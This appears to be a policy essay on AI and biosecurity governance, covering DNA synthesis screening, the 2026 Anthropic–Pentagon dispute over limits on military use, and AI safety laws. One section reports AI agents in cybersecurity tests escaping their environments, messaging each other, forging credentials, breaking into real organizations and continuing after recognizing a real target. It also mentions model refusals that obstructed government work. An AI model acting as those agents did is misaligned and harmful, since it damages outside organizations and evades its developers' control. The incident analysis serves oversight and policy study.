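Few voluntary arrangements in AI security have such good evidence that they made a difference. The researchers measured the flaw before and after the repair, and without them the suppliers would probably have found it much later. The incentives also favoured cooperation. In terms of the compliance rule, a supplier that already screens orders can install a better filter at very little cost, and no company loses a customer to a rival by doing so.

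The same update did not help suppliers that had no screening software. Zakaria and colleagues count more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without advertising it. A buyer turned away by one company can try another, and neither the consortium nor Microsoft can require non-members to screen orders. Together, the two tests suggest that the partnership is good at repairing software but much worse at ensuring that suppliers refuse suspicious orders.

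Suppliers could also warn each other about customers they have refused. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for legally protecting companies that share this information. The Frontier Model Forum wants similar protection for AI developers.

### Using research money to enforce screening

HHS (2023) updated its voluntary guidance that October, the month of the influenza test. In April 2024 the White House went further and adopted the idea from 2015. It would require scientists with federal life-science funding to buy DNA, and machines that make it, from suppliers that followed its framework. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers were to screen for stretches of 200 nucleotides from 26 April 2025 and of 50 from October 2026.

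In January 2025, President Trump withdrew the AI order behind the framework, which put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May he signed a separate order on biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months. During that time, AI models improved a great deal, and suppliers didn't know which rules they would have to follow.

The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy will take full effect in October 2027. NTI considers it a workable system for the research it covers.

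| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Condition of federal research funding | Condition of funding, with stated penalties |
| Shortest dangerous stretch to detect | 200 nucleotides | 200, then 50 | 50 |
| Who vouches for the screening | Nobody | Mainly the supplier itself | NIST |
| Machines that print DNA in a laboratory | Not covered | Sales covered | New machines must refuse jobs that no verified screener has approved |

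The biggest improvement, shown in the third row, is government testing. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes how NIST will set standards and verify the screeners, while HHS keeps a public list of approved suppliers. NIST will also red-team both screeners and suppliers, in effect repeating the MIT test. This addresses the weakness of Responsible Care's audits, which didn't test results.

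Penalties fall on the buyer. A scientist who uses an unapproved supplier can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. This should make universities police their own laboratories. It also gives suppliers a strong commercial reason to qualify, although they face no fine for staying off the list.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays three specialists' reactions, gathered by *Science* magazine, to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much so quickly. Esvelt thought the rules would make misuse harder, though he found some of their terms vague and worried about the 50-nucleotide threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover only new DNA-printing machines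 and encourage, but do not require, manufacturers to take back old ones. She would like more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

The policy also leaves out anyone who doesn't take federal money. An estimated 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and Trump's 2025 executive order had aimed to extend screening to this group. The new policy only encourages suppliers to screen all orders. Many probably will, because running two systems is awkward, but a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

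### Proposals to bind every supplier

Only a law can require those companies to screen orders. In January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the first bipartisan bill that would require private suppliers to screen. The House has its own version. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer that sells to American or foreign customers. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Legislators in New York and California have also proposed state laws.

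Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favours the Senate bill, five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress had already signed a letter asking the White House for mandatory standards. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The AI companies gave up little by signing, since other companies would have to do the screening. The DNA makers' support is more telling. As in the two-company game, a supplier that already pays for screening gains when its rivals have to pay too.

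Mehta and Hopkins, who favour compulsory screening, warn that large suppliers can comply more easily than small ones and could use regulation to protect their position. They suggest public NIST standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

A US law would also affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make up 30 to 40 per cent of the world market. They think screening rules for the US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already belong to the IGSC. The law would not affect suppliers with no American customers.

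Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90 per cent refers only to suppliers that screen, only just meeting both goals would leave about 28 per cent of all suppliers either not screening or failing the tests. That would be a large improvement on 2023, but a determined buyer would still have many suppliers to try.

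Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. Mehta and Hopkins note that it has no enforcement mechanism comparable to the American funding condition. New Zealand's government has proposed compulsory screening as part of a wider bill on gene technology, but the bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would go further than current US policy. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen orders, whoever the customer is. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

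Whether a fine of that size is enough depends on how often auditors catch offenders. In the earlier example, the supplier that charged $100 an order spent 1.2 per cent of its revenue on expert review. The maximum fine alone would make that review worth paying for if a supplier that skipped it had at least a 24 per cent chance of being caught. At $25 an order, review takes 4.8 per cent of revenue and the chance would have to be at least 96 per cent, because the fine shrinks with revenue while the cost of review stays the same. If DNA prices keep falling, European auditors will need to test suppliers often or find ways to make review cheaper.

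## Military procurement and company limits on use

The new US policy on DNA orders uses federal money to make suppliers more careful. In AI, the government has also used its buying power to press for looser safeguards. In February 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic that it would label the company a risk to national security unless it dropped its last limits on military use.

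### Who controls a model after the military buys it

Several controls limit what a soldier can do with a commercial AI model, and different people can change each of them.

| Control | What it can stop | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Uses that both sides agreed to rule out, if somebody notices a breach | Buyer and supplier together |
| Company's usage policy | Uses that the supplier bans, if the contract includes the policy | The supplier, for future contracts |
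| Training | Requests that the model has learned to refuse | The supplier, by training a new model |
| Filters and monitoring | Requests that the software recognizes as harmful | Whoever runs the system |
| Law and military rules | Illegal uses and breaches of orders | Congress for laws, the department for its own rules |

The supplier may keep very little of this control. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the department gets a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two court rulings on the dispute, Anthropic can't see the department's prompts and can't alter or shut down a model already deployed. Claude Gov's monitoring system scores prompts for risk, but it can't block them and Anthropic can't read the scores. The usage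 policy for military work is therefore "a purely contractual limit".

Anthropic decides what it trains each new model to refuse, and refusals have obstructed government work before. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. The department tests each new model before approving it, so it has a chance to catch such refusals.

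The military's own rules would still apply without any company limits. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. But the directive doesn't ban these weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A contract for "any lawful use" therefore gives the Pentagon a large say in what the contract allows.

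### How company policies changed

Between 2024 and 2026, four leading developers all made more room for military customers.

| Company | Earlier position | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned "military and warfare" uses | Removed those words in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons |
| Anthropic | Made no public exceptions for governments | Announced exceptions for selected agencies in June 2024, such as analysing foreign intelligence |
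| Meta | Banned military use of its Llama models | Made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024 |
| Google | Promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Dropped both promises in February 2025 |

The companies didn't need outside approval for any of these changes. Google's 2018 AI principles were among the best-known promises in the industry, and the company withdrew its two pledges on weapons and surveillance by revising the web page that listed them. Meta's ban on military use of Llama was weak from the start, because anyone can download the model's weights and Meta can't see what they do with them.

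Anthropic loosened its terms further, and by January 2026 its policy for the department permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the federal district court for the Northern District of California. The military's dispute was therefore with a company that was willing to work with it. In July 2025 Anthropic had won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

### From negotiation to blacklist

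In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two that had always been in its terms for the department: bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets by itself.

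Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so requiring only that use be "lawful" was too weak a limit.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the strategy as also calling for models "free from usage policy constraints".

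Relations worsened over a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm, about the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said this made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

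Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government can't do without it.

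Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, although the department would keep using Claude for up to six months. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

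The ban quickly spread beyond the military. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for questions about nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to the company. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The extracts it published allow all lawful uses but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. A few days later OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It kept control of its safety filters and said it would run the models only in the cloud, where it can update those filters.

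OpenAI's terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but the weapons clause depends on rules that the department partly writes. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood when it signed. If a court agreed, later changes in policy wouldn't weaken the clause. In an internal memo that leaked soon afterwards, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangements "safety theater". He had a reason to disparage a rival that was replacing his company, and outsiders have too little information to judge whether he was right.

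### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended all the measures before her on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in military buying during an active conflict. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

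| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010s rule on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
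| Did the department punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation and the wider boycott aside | The designation stands |

The rulings don't formally contradict each other on the definition of a risk, because the 2018 law is broader. In Washington, the judges disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so it could deny the department a function it wanted. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception, not a supplier that openly states its terms. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

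The courts disagreed more directly about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any business, and that the department acted only when the company refused the clause. Judge Lin noted that the limits had been in place for years without causing alarm, and that nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

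The refusal and the publicity came too close together for timing alone to settle the question. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation is better evidence, and it supports Judge Lin's view because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government was expected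 to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Anthropic's designation under the 2018 law was therefore still in force at the start of December. It keeps Claude out of the department's systems and contractors' work on those systems. Under Judge Lin's ruling, contractors may still use Claude for other work.

### The department's case and Anthropic's

The department's best argument is that an elected government should decide how the military fights, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's managers. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. By Michael's account, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit, but a call would be useless if missiles were already in the air.

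Testing the current model doesn't fully answer this worry. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas points out that the military will need a new and very different model within months. The department can test that one too, but no test covers every situation in a war, and a model might refuse for the first time in the middle of an operation.

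Anthropic's best argument is that it knows what its product can't do. Suppose a model wrongly identifies a target once in 1,000 decisions. An army that used it for 20,000 decisions would make about 20 mistakes, any of which could kill civilians. A lawful use can still demand more reliability than the model has. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. This largely answers the complaint that the company wanted a veto over operations, since the department could have used a different model.

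The department was entitled to stop buying Claude, as Judge Lin accepted. The department's case for calling Anthropic a security risk is much weaker. It had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with both limits on use in place. It then threatened to force the company to keep supplying Claude, and continued negotiating with the company after the designation. In court, it backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation.

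### When the customer is also the regulator

The government kept working with Anthropic in other roles. Senior White House officials discussed cooperation on Claude Mythos with Amodei on 17 April. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the NSA, part of the Defense Department, began using the model around that time. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Amodei signed the White House accord.

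A company that offends officials as a supplier may worry about how they will regulate its next model, which gives it another reason to share less in voluntary testing. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has shared less, but the stop-work orders show that a dispute over military terms can interrupt work with an agency that helps make models safer.

The designation also greatly increased the revenue that a company could lose by keeping a limit on use. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most about $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. A supplier that refuses a customer's terms normally risks losing that contract, but Anthropic also risked losing customers with no connection to the military.

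Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat. Other suppliers could decide it is safer to set no limits on use, or to keep quiet about a model's weaknesses until after signing. Keeping quiet would be worse for the military, which needs to know that a model is unreliable before relying on it.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's refusal reduced the risk. The company kept its promise despite considerable harm to itself, and most of the pledges signed since 2023 have required less. But Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and, as in the two-company game, one company's restraint achieves little if a rival takes its place. The refusal may have helped to get restrictions into OpenAI's contract, since OpenAI negotiated during a public argument about exactly those uses, but it is not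 publicly known whether OpenAI would have asked for the restrictions anyway.

### Procurement as a safety tool

A military buyer can also use its contracts to make AI safer. It can demand test results, records of what a system did and proof that an operator can stop it, and refuse to pay if the supplier doesn't provide them. Such terms are stronger than a pledge because the supplier wants the money and the buyer has the product.

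National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, tells agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. It also tells them to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and follow the law. It calls for work with industry to protect data centres and AI technology, which could include joint testing.

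Those four adjectives will mean little until officials turn them into tests that a product can fail. For a system that identifies vehicles, for example, a contract could set a maximum error rate in fog, at night and when an enemy has disguised its trucks. The department would run the tests itself and repeat them for every new version. With such a contract, the two sides could also have argued about test results, which would have been more useful than arguing about who should be trusted. If Claude failed, the department would have its own reason not to use it in autonomous weapons. If it passed, Anthropic's argument about reliability would be weaker, though its objection to mass surveillance would remain.

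The department published a guide to acquiring rights in AI systems in August 2025, but its buying rules weren't ready for the dispute with Anthropic that arose within five months. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) argues that the dispute exposed a conflicted strategy.

### International guidelines

Governments have been trying to agree on principles for military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, less than three weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum. Its legally non-binding text sets out 20 principles. Governments affirm that humans remain responsible for AI-powered weapons, and they encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training for operators. They also agree to share information about national oversight where consistent with national security.

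Only 35 of the 85 attending countries endorsed the text. They included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not endorse it. These two countries have the leading AI companies, and their military contracts matter most to those companies. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's text in Seoul in 2024, so support fell even though the commitments were still voluntary.

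UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are developing a *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, which will give companies voluntary principles and practical guidance. It is also meant to show governments what responsible procurement looks like. The drafters are consulting governments, companies, universities and civil society groups, and drawing on earlier work such as the REAIM summits and UNIDIR's roundtable with Microsoft.

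In early 2026 the framework was still a proposal. Its named contributors were Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and others had asked not to be listed. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were not on the public list. Contributing doesn't commit a company to following the framework or even imply that it agrees with it, so a long list of contributors would be weak evidence of the framework's influence.

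In response to the Anthropic dispute, the drafters could recommend that suppliers disclose every limit on use before signing, that buyers say early which limits they can't accept, and that both agree on how to hand over to another supplier if talks fail. These recommendations would not bind Hegseth or his successors, but they could help smaller countries, which have less experience of buying AI and less power to demand changes from an American developer.

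### Is a contract clause firmer than a pledge?

A contract clause is more binding because a court can enforce it, and it is usually more precise because lawyers on both sides expect to argue over it.

A limit on military use may be very hard to enforce. The compliance rule depends on the chance of exposure as well as the penalty. For example, if breaching a limit would cost the buyer $100 million in damages and lost service, but the supplier has a 1 per cent chance of finding out, the expected cost is only $1 million. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and much of the work is classified, so the true chance may be very low.

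Only the parties to a contract can enforce its limits on use, and they may prefer not to. The supplier, for example, may overlook a suspected breach to keep a valuable customer. The people whom a ban on mass surveillance would protect are not parties to the contract and probably can't read it. OpenAI published extracts from its agreement, but most defence contracts are not public.

The parties can also change the clause whenever both agree. In 2026 the department demanded the removal of Anthropic's limits, which had been in force for about two years, and it had the power to make refusal extremely expensive for the company. A public pledge is easier to break than a contract clause, but a company that breaks one risks public criticism, whereas the parties could drop a secret clause without anyone outside noticing.

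Having someone independent read the records would remove much of this weakness. Claude Gov already produces risk scores that Anthropic can't see. A contract could require that these scores go to the department's inspector general, who reports to Congress as well as to the secretary and whose staff can hold security clearances.

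## What binding rules add

Unlike a contract clause, a law has a regulator to enforce it and covers companies that would rather not take part. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI models since 2024. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' systems, so what the companies did voluntarily can be compared with what these laws would have required.

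### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has the highest fines. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) puts them at up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, guard them against theft and report serious incidents.

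The EU AI Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but its models in the EU are subject to the same law as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed. The code mainly adds detail. For example, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

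California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

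New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording as California's law but is stricter in some ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

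Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

The table compares the September 2026 White House accord with the three laws that have the clearest penalties.

| | White House accord | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
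|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six companies that signed | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed or operating in New York |
| What they must disclose | Nothing to the public | Technical documents and serious incidents, to regulators | Safety framework and risk summaries, to the public; incidents, to the state | Same, plus a filing on ownership and contacts |
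| Who verifies | An auditor the company chooses | The AI Office | State officials review reports | State officials review reports |
| Maximum cost of a breach | Bad publicity | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can withdraw | Any signatory | Only a company that leaves the EU market | Nobody covered, but companies can rewrite their frameworks | Same as California |

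### Fines and self-written rules

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, or 3 per cent of turnover, while the maximum state fine of $1 million is 0.005 per cent. Suppose a breach would save the company $5 million and a regulator has a 50 per cent chance of catching it. The expected state fine is at most $500,000, so the breach would be profitable. With the maximum EU fine, the expected fine is $300 million, far more than the company would save.

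The state fines are probably large enough to make a company submit a report, which costs little, but they are much too small to make it delay a valuable model. A lawsuit by a state attorney general would also damage the company's reputation, possibly hurting it more than the fine, but a company already accepts reputational risk when it signs a pledge.

California and New York both make it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. This improves on the Seoul pledge, under which a company could ignore its framework without breaking any law. However, the company still writes the framework and can change it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

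Such rules may be hard to enforce. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the accusation and called the relevant wording in its framework ambiguous. California's justice department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If ambiguity is a good defence, companies will have a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

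### How the agents got out

OpenAI's case was the most serious. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in May, agents in training found ways to message each other and reach the internet, though OpenAI had not enabled either in many of their test environments. In July, agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. An internal research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

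Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced the company's involvement on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services during the incident.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude entered the systems of three organizations. By late September the company had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left internet access open while telling Claude that it had none.

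Claude Opus 4.7 stole credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognizing that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A newer research model stopped when it recognized that it had entered a real company's systems. Anthropic finds this hopeful but admits that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

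Meta's case became public through the press. On 6 August, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). According to The News, Irregular, which had also run this test, told Reuters that the problem was the "exact same" one Anthropic had disclosed. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* notes that Meta hadn't named the affected company or said whether the model had exposed any data.

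### Would the companies have met the deadlines?

The next table assumes that each rule applied to the incidents and that the time limit started when the company understood what had happened. New York's deadline is hypothetical because its law wasn't yet in force.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company understood what had happened | 20 July | 24 July | Unclear |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 6 August |
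| New York deadline, 72 hours | 23 July | 27 July | Unclear |
| EU code deadline, 5 days | 25 July | 29 July | Meta hasn't signed |
| California deadline, 15 days | 4 August | 8 August | Unclear |

OpenAI made its public statement before all three deadlines. Anthropic made its own in time for California's deadline but after the other two. It could still have met those two by reporting privately to regulators, since by 27 July it knew enough to start notifying the organizations that Claude had entered.

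But the state laws probably didn't require a report. Under California's law, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported anything close to that. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue that OpenAI's case qualifies, because its agents forged administrator credentials on the company's own systems, but Anthropic's and Meta's cases almost certainly don't.

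New York copied California's definition, so its shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference for an incident outside that definition. Legislators who want break-ins like these reported should widen the definition before shortening the deadline.

A deadline also can't help much if a company doesn't understand what it is seeing. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, more than seven weeks before the alert that led to the public disclosure. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board. A legal deadline would only have brought news of the break-in at Hugging Face sooner, but better internal reporting might have prevented it.

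Voluntary disclosure helped when OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents. The affected organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed that Claude had been in their systems, and without the search they might never have found out. However, Meta confirmed its incident only after a news report, which suggests that the public can't rely on every company to volunteer bad news.

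### What followed

The companies made the first changes themselves. OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some training and tightened its test environments. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior and published their own report. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble, and began arranging a review by METR.

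In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a report that the EU's AI Office had judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The clearest thing binding rules added was a regulator's power to demand answers, since outsiders who found a voluntary report incomplete could only complain.

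Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It had not fined anyone by 6 December.

The Commission has also looked into an earlier incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took over a German website in May. OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, but the case became widely known only in September. Regulators can evidently receive useful reports that the public doesn't see.

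Any EU case could fail because the AI Act exempts research. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asks whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Constantin notes that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

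The Commission's case looks stronger for models that were already on the market. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with a "pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already on the market. The exemption therefore fits Sol less well than it does the internal model that did most of the damage.

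The companies could reply that they had meant to run simulations and never planned a real-world test. They could also argue that the Commission shouldn't fine them for events before August 2026, when it gained its enforcement powers. A decision on either point would be valuable, because many dangerous tests happen before release.

### Orders and lawsuits

The US government has also imposed requirements on AI companies without a law written for AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. The order required companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of red-teaming. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump rescinded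 the order on 20 January 2025.

The reporting duty was binding, but it depended on one president's order, and another president ended it on his first day. The White House commitments of 2023 had no legal force, but that decision did not end them, so in that narrow sense a voluntary promise can last longer than a legal duty. A statute such as SB 53 is harder to remove than an order because legislators have to vote to repeal it.

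The Trump administration's order that Anthropic suspend access to a model was not based on an AI law. The order was probably the export controls of June 2026. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance and future policy. The order had an effect within days that a fine might not have had in years. But the administration had not published the level of capability that would trigger the order, so a company could not have known in advance how to avoid it.

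On 4 August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration's handling of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models was unpredictable and its standards for judging them were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators belong to the opposition party, but developers also have good reason to want clearer standards.

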